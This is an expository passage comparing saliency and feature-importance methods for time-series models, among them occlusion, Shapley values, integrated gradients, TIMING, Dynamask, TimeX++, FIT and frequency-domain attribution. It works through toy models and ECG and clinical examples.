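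Hospital records raise a further difficulty, because nurses and laboratories take measurements at irregular times. Ideally, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) would compare each measurement with no measurement at all, but the model's input has no symbol for a measurement that wasn't taken. The paper instead compares each measurement with the variable's median, which gave better results in its faithfulness tests. The scores therefore describe the effect of a value's distance from a typical one, not the effect of having taken the measurement. That effect may matter too, since doctors order some tests only for patients they are worried about.

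### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one cell or a group of cells with a filler, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. It works with any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Scoring each cell of the ECG separately takes 300 runs, plus one for the original recording.

Tonekaboni and colleagues compared a version that uses uniform random numbers as replacement values with one that draws them from the values each channel really takes. Even a real value can be implausible at a particular time. If a patient's temperature climbs throughout the record, replacing a reading from the last hour with one from the first creates what looks like a sudden drop. They found that both versions gave noisy maps for this reason on simulated series with trends.

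Occlusion scores can add up to more or less than the model's output. In the product model, setting either cell to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so each cell scores 1 and the scores total 2. In the maximum model, setting either cell to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other cell is still 1. Both cells therefore score 0, even though the output would fall to 0 if both were set to 0 together.

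The second result is more serious for time series because neighbouring observations are often nearly equal. In an ECG with 100 measurements a second, adjacent cells are a hundredth of a second apart. Suppose a model outputs the highest value in the recording, and the spike reaches 1.00 in one cell and 0.99 in the next. Occluding the highest cell lowers the output by 0.01, and occluding any other cell does nothing. The map is almost blank, although the model depends only on the spike. Many convolutional networks, a common type of classifier for series, include a similar step that keeps only the largest value in each window.

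The same effect gave near-zero LOCO scores to two near-copies of a column. An analyst may be able to find and group the duplicates in a table, but in a densely sampled series almost every cell has a near-duplicate. Occluding a longer stretch solves the problem for a single spike, but somebody has to choose its length. A window that is too short leaves part of the spike in place, and a two-second window is too long to show which beat mattered.

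### Shapley values over cells

With cells as the players, the Shapley value handles duplicates by averaging each cell's contribution over orders in which it is added before its neighbours and orders in which it is added after them. In the maximum model, the first cell added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each cell's average contribution is 1/2. In the product model, the output rises only when the second cell is added, so each cell's average is again 1/2.

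For the ECG, each order takes about 300 model runs, so 100 orders take 30,000, whereas integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred gradient computations. Halving the sampling error requires four times as many orders.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness and agree on the product model, but they can disagree on other models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs, with a filler of 0 and x = (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, because x1 is the smaller input throughout the straight route from the filler to x. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have replaced the filler. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

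The choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values has practical effects for neighbouring observations. If the maximum model receives (1, 0.99), integrated gradients gives scores of 1 and 0, while Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495. On an ECG spike, integrated gradients could put all the credit on one bright cell, which a reader might take for an exact moment of special importance. Shapley values would spread the credit over the cells near the top, which is a fairer picture of what the model could have used. But ten near-equal cells would each get about a tenth of the credit, so an important wide wave can look paler than an isolated cell with a smaller total effect. Menadjiev and colleagues regard scores for single time steps as noisy and unstable in general, which is one reason for scoring whole segments.

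Random orders also produce strange inputs. Halfway through an order, about 150 cells scattered over the recording have their real values and the other 150 are set to the filler, so the trace jumps back and forth between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such mixtures, unlike anything in the training data, could distort the scores.

In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) raise the related objection that treating every cell as a separate feature discards the order of time. Their example is a simple trading model that recommends selling just after a peak in the price and buying just after a trough. The model needs three consecutive prices to recognize either, so a single price is uninformative without its neighbours. The objection is convincing as a criticism of the fillers, which ignore the neighbouring values, but less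 so as a criticism of the scores, because the model still receives every cell in its proper position. If all three prices are necessary, the Shapley value divides the credit equally among them.

### TIMING: keeping some segments real

With a zero filler, integrated gradients scales the whole series by the same factor at each step of the route. A tenth of the way from zero to the original series, the heartbeat has the same shape at a tenth of its height. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, see two problems with this. The relations between earlier and later values never change along the route, so the gradients cannot show what happens when a pattern breaks, such as when a spike disappears while the rest of the trace stays normal. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data, which would make the gradients there unreliable.

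Both problems would be severe for a model that rescales each recording internally before analysing it. The model's output would hardly change along most of the route, so the scores would depend mainly on how it behaves when the input is almost flat.

TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values while the rest of the series shrinks. At each point along the route, the algorithm

1. multiplies the whole series by α,
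2. picks a number of random segments, each in one channel, and restores their real values,
3. computes the gradient and discards it for the restored cells.

It then averages each cell's gradients over the points at which that cell was shrunk, and multiplies the average by the cell's value. Because the method makes a new random choice at every point, it doesn't need many separate runs of integrated gradients, and takes about as much computation as a single run. On intensive-care records with 48 hours and about 30 channels, it took 0.04 seconds per patient.

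The product model shows how this changes the scores. When both cells shrink, x1 scores 1/2, as before. When only x1 shrinks and x2 keeps its real value, the gradient for x1 is always 1, so x1 scores 1, the same as under occlusion. If x2 keeps its real value half of the time, x1 averages 3/4, and so does x2. TIMING therefore lies between integrated gradients, which shrinks every cell, and occlusion, which removes one cell and leaves the rest in place. The two scores sum to 1.5 rather than 1, so completeness is lost. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this loss and accept it in order to test each cell in several contexts.

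They keep segments rather than scattered cells because stretches of a series carry meaning that single points lack. The maximum model suggests another reason. If the algorithm kept cells independently at random, a shrunken cell in a spike would nearly always have a neighbour at its real value that could take its place, so the shrunken cell's gradient would be near zero. With segments, neighbouring cells tend to shrink together.

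On the intensive-care records, the two versions differed only slightly. On the paper's own removal measure, plain integrated gradients scored 0.342, versions with scattered cells scored between 0.350 and 0.354, and TIMING scored 0.366. When the test replaced cells with averages instead of zeros, scores ranged only from 0.172 to 0.177. The larger gain thus appears when the test fills removed cells with zeros, as the method itself does. Keeping real segments also creates abrupt edges, where a full-height beat may sit next to one at a tenth of its height, so the altered series are closer to the original but not necessarily more realistic. Because the formula still multiplies by the cell's value, a reading of zero still receives no attribution.

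TIMING is one of several attempts to redesign the route and the filler. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026), which explains how models find the start and end of actions in video, restores the time steps in many different orders and averages the results, as Shapley sampling does. It restores them in groups that follow the model's structure, which keeps the number of steps manageable.

### Dynamask: fitting a mask to one series

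Another approach is to learn a mask that marks a small set of cells sufficient to reproduce the prediction. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, the saliency map consists of a number *m* between 0 and 1 for each cell, and the method adjusts all the numbers together until the marked cells are sufficient.

The mask acts on the input by mixing each real value with a filler:

new value = m·x + (1 − m)·μ.

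A cell with *m* = 1 keeps its value, and a cell with *m* = 0 becomes μ. In one version of Dynamask, μ is the average of the same channel over a window around that time step. Another version blurs the series more strongly as *m* falls. A third, for forecasting, averages only past values because later values are unknown. All three replacements follow the local level of the series, so a masked stretch is smooth and does not drop to zero.

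The algorithm starts from an initial mask and improves it by repeated gradient steps. It minimizes a sum of three terms:

- an error term, which grows as the prediction for the altered series departs from the original prediction,
- an area term, which pushes a chosen fraction *a* of the mask values towards 1 and the rest towards 0,
- an optional term that penalizes jumps in the mask from one time step to the next.

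Without the area term, a mask of all ones would be a perfect solution but explain nothing. The user can set *a* directly or look for the smallest *a* that keeps the error below a threshold. Each series requires its own optimization, which must be repeated for several values of *a* if the user is looking for the smallest one.

For the product model with filler 0, the mask has to keep both cells. For the maximum model it keeps one, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) score equally well on the objective. The map can therefore omit a near-duplicate cell even though the model would have done equally well with it. The penalty on jumps helps with neighbouring cells, since it favours marking a whole spike over part of it, but it also smooths the map for models that depend on single readings. Masks also don't show whether a reading raises or lowers the model's output.

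Masking with a moving average can also miss important readings. Where a series is flat or changes slowly, each reading almost equals the average of its neighbours, so masking it changes almost nothing, and the area term pushes its score to 0. Dynamask is well suited to finding spikes and sudden changes, but it can overlook a model's reliance on a steady high blood pressure.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on simulated data in which only one of three channels mattered at any time, so a third of the cells were relevant. Dynamask marked 32% of the cells, and integrated gradients marked 87%. This supports the claim that masks select fewer cells, but both figures depend on counting a cell as marked when its score is above 0.5, and the area term is designed to push mask values toward 0 or 1. The accuracy of the selection is less certain. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a precision score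 that is high when most of the marked cells are relevant. They reported 0.88 for Dynamask, but Jang and colleagues obtained 0.34 for it on data of the same design. Results for learned masks may therefore depend heavily on settings and implementation.

Later methods learn more than the mask. Extrmask (2023) also learns the values that replace masked inputs, and ContraLSP (2024) compares series to keep the altered inputs close to real data.

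### TimeX++: training a network to draw the masks

*TIMEX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name for classifiers. The method trains a network once to produce masks for any series. It tries to repair two defects in its predecessor, TimeX, which had the same aim.

Both defects arise because a masked series looks unlike real data, so the classifier's output for it is unreliable. TimeX trained a copy of the classifier on masked series to deal with this, which requires knowing the original's architecture and parameters. It also allows what Liu and colleagues call signalling. For example, the masking network might keep one high reading whenever the label is "not healthy" and one low reading whenever it is "healthy". The copy can learn this code and predict every label correctly, even though the original classifier never used those readings.

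TimeX++ goes through these steps for each series during training:

1. A network, the extractor, gives every cell a probability of being kept, and the algorithm turns the probabilities into a mask of ones and zeros.
2. Random noise replaces the dropped cells, with the mean and variance that the data have at that position.
3. A second network, the conditioner, produces a new series that stays close to this noisy one but resembles real data.
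4. The original classifier, unchanged, labels the new series.

Training adjusts both networks so that the label matches the original prediction. Penalties keep the new series near the real data and near its noisy version, limit the share of cells kept, and discourage scattered masks. The probabilities from step 1 are the saliency scores. After training, the extractor needs only one run to map an unseen series, which is useful when someone needs thousands of maps.

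Because the original classifier is applied to the result, a private code between two networks is much harder to establish. However, the conditioner also learns to preserve the label, so it could in principle restore evidence that the mask had removed, and only the penalties discourage this. An error in a map may also come from the extractor's training rather than the classifier. Liu and colleagues report that TimeX++ outperforms earlier methods on eight datasets, but Jang and colleagues, using a different removal test, found that it scored far below plain integrated gradients on intensive-care records.

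*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) develops the method further. One version produces saliency maps, and another looks for small changes to a series that would give it a different label. Irregular data remain a limitation because, according to the hospital-records paper, TimeX, TimeX++ and Extrmask all assume measurements at regular intervals.

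### FIT: scoring the shift in a running prediction

Some models, such as a monitor that estimates a patient's risk each hour, update their prediction at every time step. FIT, a method by Tonekaboni and colleagues, scores each new observation by how well it accounts for the latest change in that prediction.

It measures change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is 0 when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. For channel *i* at time *t*,

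FIT(*i*, *t*) = KL(full prediction ‖ previous prediction) − KL(full prediction ‖ prediction with only channel *i* updated).

The first term is the size of the shift since the previous step. The second is the part of that shift that remains unexplained when the model receives all the past data but only one of the new readings.

Suppose the predicted risk rises from 0.20 to 0.60 in an hour. The KL divergence between these predictions is 0.38. With only the new heart rate, the model would have predicted 0.50, which reduces the divergence from the final prediction to 0.02, so the heart rate scores 0.38 − 0.02 = 0.36. With only the new blood pressure, it would have predicted 0.15, which raises the divergence to 0.53, so the blood pressure scores −0.15. A negative score means that the reading on its own moves the prediction further from its final value.

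The model cannot run with one new reading and gaps for the others, so FIT fills the gaps with a generator, a separate model trained on the series without their labels. The generator draws plausible values for the missing channels given the past and the reading under test, and FIT averages the model's predictions over many such draws. This requires training the generator and running the model on a batch of draws for every cell. The filled-in values are consistent with both the series' past and the links between channels. FIT can also score several channels together, which is useful when only a joint change in heart rate and blood pressure is alarming.

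With a single channel, FIT has no other channels to leave out, so the unexplained part is always 0 and the map shows only how much the prediction moved at each step. Even with many channels, FIT assigns little importance to an early reading that matters only in combination with a later one, because the prediction hardly moved when the early reading arrived. WinIT, the method of *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions*, extends FIT by aggregating an observation's importance over time.

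Realistic fillers have the same problem as conditional removal in tables. FIT can assign importance to a channel that the model doesn't use if the generator uses that channel to fill in one that the model does use. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) finds a similar problem across time steps. When values depend on their own past, some methods of this kind cannot separate a direct effect from one that passes through another variable. To find out which channels the model itself uses, one can compare FIT's map with a map whose fillers don't depend on the readings that were kept.

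## Where saliency and feature importance differ

A column of a table means the same thing in every row, but a time step usually does not mean the same thing in every series. In a set of three-second ECGs, time step 137 may be the top of the spike in one recording and a flat stretch between beats in another, because recordings don't start at a fixed point in the heartbeat. The claim that a model relies on age can therefore apply to all patients, while the claim that it relies on time step 137 rarely makes sense for more than one recording.

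The channels of a time series are like the columns of a table in that each has the same meaning in every sample. A given ECG lead, for example, is the same view of the heart in every patient. The difficulty comes from the time axis. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) point out in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series* that channels can be listed in any order without changing the meaning of the series, whereas swapping two time steps changes the data.

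### Averaging maps over many series

Analysts average saliency maps over many series, position by position, just as they average absolute SHAP scores over the rows of a table. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on TimeSeries Data* (2021) lists the class-average activation map as a global explanation. This map averages one kind of saliency map over all the series in a class.

In a small example of what can go wrong, each series has 100 time steps of weak noise, and half of the series also contain a ten-step pulse. The pulse is equally likely to start at any step, and it wraps round to the beginning if it runs past the end. A model detects the pulse perfectly, and the saliency map for each series with a pulse gives 0.1 to each of the ten pulse steps and 0 to the other 90.

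Each of these maps is correct, but their average is 0.01 at every step. Step 37, for example, lies inside the pulse in only a tenth of the series that have one, and it scores 0.1 in those, so its average score is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A model that used all 100 steps equally in every series would produce the same average, so the average cannot distinguish such a model from one that detects short events.

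A table could summarize each series as a row with two columns, the maximum value and the time step at which it occurs. A model trained on this table would rely almost entirely on the maximum value, because the time of the maximum is random whether or not there is a pulse. Permutation importance and SAGE would both give nearly all the importance to that column.

Using the 100 raw values as columns does not have this effect. Suppose the model reports a pulse whenever any value exceeds a threshold. Shuffling the values at step 37 across the series causes an error only when a value from a pulse lands in a series without one. Only 5% of the values at that step belong to a pulse, and the error occurs in 2.5% of all series. Each of the 100 columns gets this same small score.

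Shifting every map so that the pulse starts at the same step repairs the average. The ten pulse steps then average 0.1 and the rest 0. This requires locating the pulse, and it assumes that the same pattern gets the same scores wherever it occurs. Balestra and colleagues tested that assumption by placing the same short recording at the start, middle and end of a longer window filled with noise. They compared the order of the scores inside the recording using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. For integrated gradients on power demand data, the correlation was 0.85 with a recurrent network, which reads the series one step at a time, but only 0.06 with a convolutional network and 0.03 with a transformer. Some of this variation may be faithful to the model, since a network can use the same shape differently at different positions. Even so, averaging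 aligned maps from either of the last two networks would combine maps that rank the same steps in nearly unrelated orders.

### Summing a map over time

Summing a saliency map over time gives one score per channel. Because a channel has the same meaning in every series, these scores can be compared between series and averaged over them. However, they generally differ from the scores the channels would receive if each whole channel were treated as a single feature.

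In the model f = a1·a2·b, a1 and a2 are the values of channel *a* at two time steps and b is a single value of channel *b*. All three inputs are 1 and the filler is 0. The output is 1 only when all three have their real values, so the last cell added gets the whole gain in any order. Each cell comes last in a third of the orders and therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the players are the two whole channels, a1 and a2 enter together. Each channel then comes last in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

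| Players | Channel *a* | Channel *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Three cells, then summed by channel | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Two whole channels | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both rows are correct, but only the second gives the channels equal credit. The gap widens as the output requires more readings from one channel. If it required 24 readings of *a* and one of *b*, the cells of *a* would total 24/25, while the whole channel would still get 1/2. Summing over cells can therefore give a channel more credit just because the output depends on more separate readings from it.

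*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) derives the general condition under which summed scores and group scores differ. The Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the inputs that take part in it. A joint effect of a1 and b alone is split in half under either choice of players. The scores differ when a joint effect involves several inputs from one group together with inputs from outside it, as in a1·a2·b. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) report simulations consistent with this in *groupShapley*. They added products of two columns from different groups to a linear model, and the summed scores still matched the group scores when the columns were independent. The scores differed when the groups were correlated, because the filler values for removed columns then depend on the columns that keep their real values.

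Adding up importance scores can also be a problem with tabular data. Many models need a variable such as blood group split into several yes-or-no columns, and analysts often add up the Shapley values of those columns to score the variable. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls this practice "generally not justified and false", because the encoding changes the number of players in the Shapley calculation.

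In a trained model, scores can depend heavily on whether the players are individual cells or whole channels. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, built a forecasting task around two nearly identical channels and compared the pair's scores with the rise in error when both were removed together. The pair's scores totalled about 104% of that rise when the players were cells and 347% when they were whole channels. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the difference to off-manifold inputs, since removing one channel's entire history while keeping its near-copy creates a combination that was absent from the model's training data.

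### Redundant neighbours and thousands of scores

Near-duplicates are easier to find and group in a table than in a time series, where much of the redundancy comes from the sampling rate. If a device records the same heartbeat at 500 measurements a second instead of 100, and the model treats both recordings alike, the score for the spike is spread over five times as many cells. Each cell's score falls to about a fifth, while the score for age stays the same. The brightness of a single cell therefore means little without the sampling rate, and the total over a stretch of the series is easier to interpret.

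Channels can be redundant too. A standard clinical ECG has twelve leads. Six come from electrodes on the limbs, but only two of those six are independent, and the other four are sums and differences of those two. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* trained networks to output the height of a particular wave in each lead and checked whether the maps concentrated on that lead. The maps did this less for the limb leads than for the chest leads. A network can calculate the height in one limb lead from the others, so this is not necessarily a fault in the maps.

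The same networks take 2.5 seconds of data from twelve leads at 100 measurements a second, so a saliency map for one prediction has 250 × 12 = 3,000 scores. Maps for one such segment from each of the 21,799 recordings in the ECG dataset would contain about 65 million scores. A global importance measure gives one score per column no matter how many rows there are, so the bike rental table, which had 12 columns, would get 12 scores.

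A column's global importance score is less noisy than a cell's score in a single saliency map, because it averages over thousands of rows and much of the random error cancels. The cell's score rests on one prediction. The ECG study found that averaging gradient maps over beats and patients reduced their noise very effectively, but the beats had to be aligned.

When a model has many inputs, Jullum and colleagues recommend scoring groups of inputs instead of single ones. They suggest chunks of a time series as one application.

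### From a place in the series to something one can act on

Feature importance assigns scores to named columns, so the reader knows what to investigate. If blood pressure has a high score, a doctor can check the reading or ask whether lowering it would help the patient. The score isn't evidence that lowering it would help, but it does identify a variable that a trial could change. A high saliency score for cell 137 of a finished recording identifies only a moment, and the reader still has to work out what about that moment mattered.

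This problem arose in the ECG study with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that widens the QRS spike to at least 120 milliseconds. The maps highlighted the spike in lead V1, but could not show whether the networks were using its width, its height or some detail of its shape. If the input had been a table with a column for QRS width, feature importance would have given that column its own score. To find out whether the networks used width, the researchers collected recordings with wide spikes, found the direction in a network's internal activations that separated them from other recordings, and measured whether moving in that direction raised the predicted probability of the fault. It did so consistently in both networks they tested.

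Some properties of a time series have no specific location in it. The variability of the intervals between beats, for example, belongs to the recording as a whole. The absence of a pattern has no location either. The tables of pattern counts that Spinnato and colleagues build can give a high score to a pattern that does not occur in the series, and that score cannot be mapped back to any point in it.

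A saliency map preserves the timing of the readings, which a table of summary features discards. If a map for a failing pump highlights the readings at 14:03, an engineer can look up what happened in the plant then, whereas a high score for "maximum pressure" doesn't show when the maximum occurred.

### What "removed" means in a series

Replacing a patient's age with the average age gives another possible age. The closest counterpart in a time series is to replace a value with the average at its time step, which assumes that the time step means the same thing in every series. Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Explanation Space*, consider this impractical for series whose patterns shift. For example, the average of many unaligned ECGs is close to a flat line, so using it is much like replacing values with zero.

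Rescaling makes zero misleading even for signals that have an "off" state. Consider an appliance that draws 1,000 watts for a tenth of the day and nothing for the rest. Its mean is 100 watts and its standard deviation is 300, so after rescaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, "off" becomes −0.33 and "on" becomes 3. Replacing an idle period with a filler of 0 therefore makes the appliance appear to draw 100 watts, and the map can highlight hours in which nothing happened. Rezaei and Liu found such artefacts in maps for real appliance data. They removed the artefacts by shifting each series so that its lowest value was 0, and giving the model the original minimum as an extra input so that it could undo the shift.

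This doesn't help with an ECG, whose lowest value is not an "off" state. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* instead uses a resting ECG as the filler, on the grounds that cardiologists judge a trace by how it departs from a normal one. For a model that recognizes physical exertion, "removed" then has an easily understood meaning, "as if this person were at rest". But the resting trace and the trace being explained may start at different phases of the heartbeat. Integrated gradients would then compare a spike with a flat stretch and score a difference unrelated to exertion.

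To avoid this, the method tries every shift of the resting trace within one heartbeat and keeps the best match, which is the shift that gives the largest sum when the two traces are multiplied point by point. But shifting the resting trace doesn't change its heart rate. A runner's heart beats faster, so if the first beats line up, later ones will drift apart. More of the original problem returns as the recording gets longer and the exertion increases.

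### When the two notions coincide

When every series starts at the same event, a time step means the same thing in each one. The ECG study cut out each heartbeat from 300 milliseconds before the peak of the spike to 500 milliseconds after it, which gives 80 positions. It then aggregated the maps over the 100 recordings with the highest predicted probability for each diagnosis. For an enlarged left ventricle, both networks relied most on the spike's peak in leads V5, V1 and V6. One common clinical rule adds the height of the peak in V5 to the depth of the following dip in V1, so the average map can be compared with medical practice, unlike the flat map of the moving pulse.

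The beats align exactly only at the tip of the spike, and the timing of the T wave still varies with heart rate. The study therefore also averaged the scores within each segment of the heartbeat, weighting each time step by a separate model's estimate of how likely it is to belong to that segment. According to the study, an aggregated beat cannot show variation from one beat to the next, and other kinds of data are hard to align.

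**Fixed lags.** A forecaster that receives the last 24 hours has the most recent hour in position 24 every time. One can put the same values into a table with columns such as "one hour ago" and "two hours ago", and these columns keep their meaning from row to row. If the forecaster is also linear, the score of each cell is simply

coefficient × (value − filler),

and integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all return this number. It is also the SHAP value of the corresponding column, so the map and the local feature importance are identical. Events tied to the clock still move, though. The midnight reading is one hour old at 1 a.m. and 13 hours old at 1 p.m., and averaging over all forecasts mixes the two.

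Jullum and colleagues prove that the summed scores within a group equal the group's score if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are independent. They remark that real problems rarely meet these conditions, although the two scores can agree without them. If values are replaced with a fixed filler, the groups do not need to be independent, because replacing one group changes only that group's term.

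Each case removes only part of the difference:

| Case | Can one average maps position by position? | Do cell scores add up to the channel's Shapley value? |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned series | Yes, most safely near the aligned event | Not in general |
| Fixed lags | Yes | Not in general |
| Additive across channels, fixed filler | Only if positions also keep their meaning | Yes |
| Linear model on fixed lags | Yes | Yes |

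An example shows why the third row needs its condition. If a model adds a pulse detector for one channel to a function of another channel, the pulse channel's cell scores add up correctly in every series, and their average by position is as flat as before.

### Are cells simply features?

The wording of Ismail and colleagues suggests that a saliency map is local feature importance with cells as the features, which is correct for a single prediction. Running SHAP on the 300 cells of an ECG, entered as a row with 300 columns, gives the Shapley saliency map for the same filler, because the formula does not refer to time.

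The equivalence weakens when there is more than one series. With tabular data, one can compare two patients' scores for age, rank columns by their average absolute SHAP value, or advise a hospital on which measurements to keep collecting. In the pulse example, comparing two series' scores at step 37 means comparing a pulse with noise. All hundred steps tie in the global ranking, so there is no reason to keep or drop any particular step.

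Averaging scores across examples is informative only if an input keeps its meaning from one example to the next. Named columns nearly always do, and time steps seldom do. Badly designed tables can have the same defect as time series. If a hospital's table has columns called "first drug listed" and "second drug listed", and clerks enter the drugs in no particular order, averages over those columns are as uninformative as the average pulse map. The view is therefore right about how the scores are computed, but misleading if it is taken to mean that cells can be pooled like columns.

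It also suggests a remedy: scoring units that do keep their meaning. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes each series by events such as rises, falls, peaks and troughs, groups similar events into clusters, and scores each cluster for its part in the prediction. It then merges similar clusters across series and ranks them by the square root of their summed absolute scores, a formula taken from a method for tabular data.

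The clusters still depend partly on position, because the description of each event includes its time. This suits patterns that shift by a few steps. But the pulse can occur anywhere, so the method would either split its peaks into many clusters by time or merge them into one peak at about step 50, give or take 29. The merged peak would at least have the correct height, and readers could see from the wide spread that they shouldn't take the time literally.

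## Scores for segments, patterns and frequencies

A model can base its prediction on the frequency or trend of a time series, which are properties of many readings together and not of any single one. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, tested saliency maps in this situation. They trained neural networks to classify simulated series and computed maps with integrated gradients, SHAP and two other methods. The maps failed systematically when the class depended on a property such as the dominant frequency instead of a pattern at a particular place.

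A longer journal version, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), describes ten simulated tasks. In four of them, the class depends on whether the series contains a short pattern, one fifth the length of the series. In the other six, it depends on the frequency, height or phase (shift in time) of the strongest wave. Most of the networks had learned to use these properties. Their accuracy was between 91% and 97% on the frequency tasks and at least 92% on the height tasks, so guessing does not explain the poor maps for those tasks. On the phase tasks, however, one kind of network scored only 52%, so there was little in its predictions for a map to explain.

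### Why a map cannot show a frequency

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a small network by hand so that they would know exactly how it worked. It has two filters, one that lets through waves slower than 2.5 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) and one that lets through faster waves. The network averages the positive part of each filtered series, which gives one output for slow waves and one for fast waves. When they computed integrated gradients for a wave, the map brightened and faded at regular intervals, and they found it hard to tell from this what the network was responding to.

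The arithmetic explains why. Take an idealized fast filter that keeps every wave above 2.5 Hz at full height and removes everything else. For a 4 Hz wave with *n* readings and a filler of zero, integrated gradients gives each cell the score

|xᵢ| / 2n.

The map is bright at every peak and trough and dark in between, so it shows little more than the shape of the wave. A second model has no filter and outputs half the average distance of the readings from zero. It responds to waves of any frequency, but its map for this series is exactly the same. Nobody could tell from the maps that the two models would give completely different outputs for a 1 Hz wave.

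The map gets worse if the series also contains a 1 Hz wave. The fast filter removes this slow wave, so the first model's output stays the same, but the score of each cell now depends on the slow wave too. In a cell where the fast wave is at 0.5 and the slow wave is at −0.8, the reading is −0.3, and the score falls from 0.5/2n to −0.3/2n. These changes cancel out over the whole series, so the total is still correct.

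Kechris and colleagues explain how time series differ from images. Each pixel in a photograph belongs to one object, because an object in front hides the one behind it. A reading in a time series is the sum of everything happening at that moment, so a score for the reading cannot separate the parts.

### Scoring frequencies and other components

Schröder and colleagues suggested that integrated gradients might work for such properties if somebody redesigned it. Kechris and colleagues did this with cross-domain integrated gradients, which scores the components of a series instead of its cells. The best-known way to split a series into components is the Fourier transform, which writes it as a sum of waves of fixed frequencies. The inverse transform adds the waves up again. The method goes through these steps:

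1. Transform the real series and the filler series into components.
2. Move from the filler's components to the real ones in equal steps.
3. At each step, turn the components back into a series, run the unchanged model on it, and compute how fast the output changes with each component.
4. Average these gradients for each component, and multiply the average by the difference between the component's real value and its filler.

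Write T for the transform, z for the real components and ẑ for the filler's. The score of component *i* is then

(zᵢ − ẑᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(T⁻¹(ẑ + α(z − ẑ))) / ∂zᵢ dα.

This applies the ordinary formula to a model whose inputs are components. The Fourier transform represents each frequency with two numbers, usually written as one complex number, which together determine the height and phase of the wave. Ordinary integrated gradients doesn't accept complex inputs, but Kechris and colleagues prove that one can compute a score for each of the two numbers and add them.

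The scores still satisfy completeness. The paper also lists path independence as a guarantee, but as with ordinary integrated gradients, this holds only for the sum of the scores, not for the scores of individual frequencies.

In the example with two waves, the map for the first model assigns all the credit to the 4 Hz wave and exactly zero to the 1 Hz wave. The map for the model without a filter divides the credit between them, so the maps distinguish the two models. They would not if the input contained only the 4 Hz wave, because no other wave could receive credit. The demonstration with the hand-built network has this weakness because each test series contained a single wave. The map would have highlighted the right frequency whatever the network did with other frequencies.

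With the Fourier transform, the new method runs the model on the same altered series as ordinary integrated gradients. Halving every wave in a series halves the series, so a straight path through the components is also a straight path through the readings. Kechris and colleagues show that the frequency scores can be computed from the ordinary method's averaged gradients, which makes them equal to the scores from an earlier technique called virtual inspection layers. The frequency map therefore adds up the same gradients by wave instead of by moment, with no new measurements of the model, and it has the same problem with models that rescale their input.

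#### Two medical tests

Kechris and colleagues applied the method to a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. Arm movement adds other waves to the sensor's signal. In one recording, the estimate was wrong by 0.93 beats per minute, and the map highlighted the heartbeat's frequency and twice that frequency, as it should. In another, the estimate was wrong by 26.78 beats per minute, and the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. From the second map, an engineer can see that the network mistook movement for a pulse.

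They also removed the highest-scored 3% of frequencies from recordings of 15 people. This changed the estimates by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 9 when they removed a random 3% of frequencies and 10 when they removed the highest-scored 3% of time points. The comparison with random frequencies is good evidence that the scores are informative. The comparison with time points is less fair, because a steady pulse is concentrated in a few frequencies but is present at almost every moment, so removing 3% of the time points cannot delete the whole pulse as removing 3% of the frequencies can.

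The second test used recordings of brain activity and a network that detects epileptic seizures. Each electrode picks up a mixture of the seizure, muscle movements and electrical noise. The method uses independent component analysis to try to separate these mixtures into their sources, then scores each source. When Kechris and colleagues kept only the highest-scored source, the predicted probability of a seizure changed by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a source chosen at random. Removing the highest-scored source changed it by 0.18, so the remaining sources evidently still contained much of the information the network uses.

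#### The choice of transform

The user chooses the transform, which must be differentiable and invertible. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce a clean-looking but misleading map. For example, if a model reads the height of a spike one cell wide, the frequency map is completely flat, because the Fourier transform represents the spike as equal amounts of every frequency. An ordinary saliency map would have a single bright cell. Splitting the series into short windows and transforming each one gives scores for both time and frequency, though with less detail in each dimension.

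No transform was best in every test. The paper compared the Fourier transform on five datasets with the cepstrum, which takes the logarithm of the Fourier components and transforms the result back. On the paper's removal measure, the cepstrum did better on four datasets and the Fourier transform did much better on the fifth. Someone who doesn't know what kind of property a model uses may have to try several transforms, and then needs a reason other than a tidy picture to prefer one.

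### Windows and segments

Other patterns have a specific location in the series but span more than one cell. Scoring stretches of time is enough for these. TimeSHAP computes Shapley values for whole time steps, grouping all the channels in each step, and WindowSHAP computes them for windows of neighbouring steps. Dividing the 300 cells of the three-second ECG into 30 windows reduces the model runs needed for each random order from about 300 to about 30. It also helps with near-duplicate neighbours, since most of them fall in the same window.

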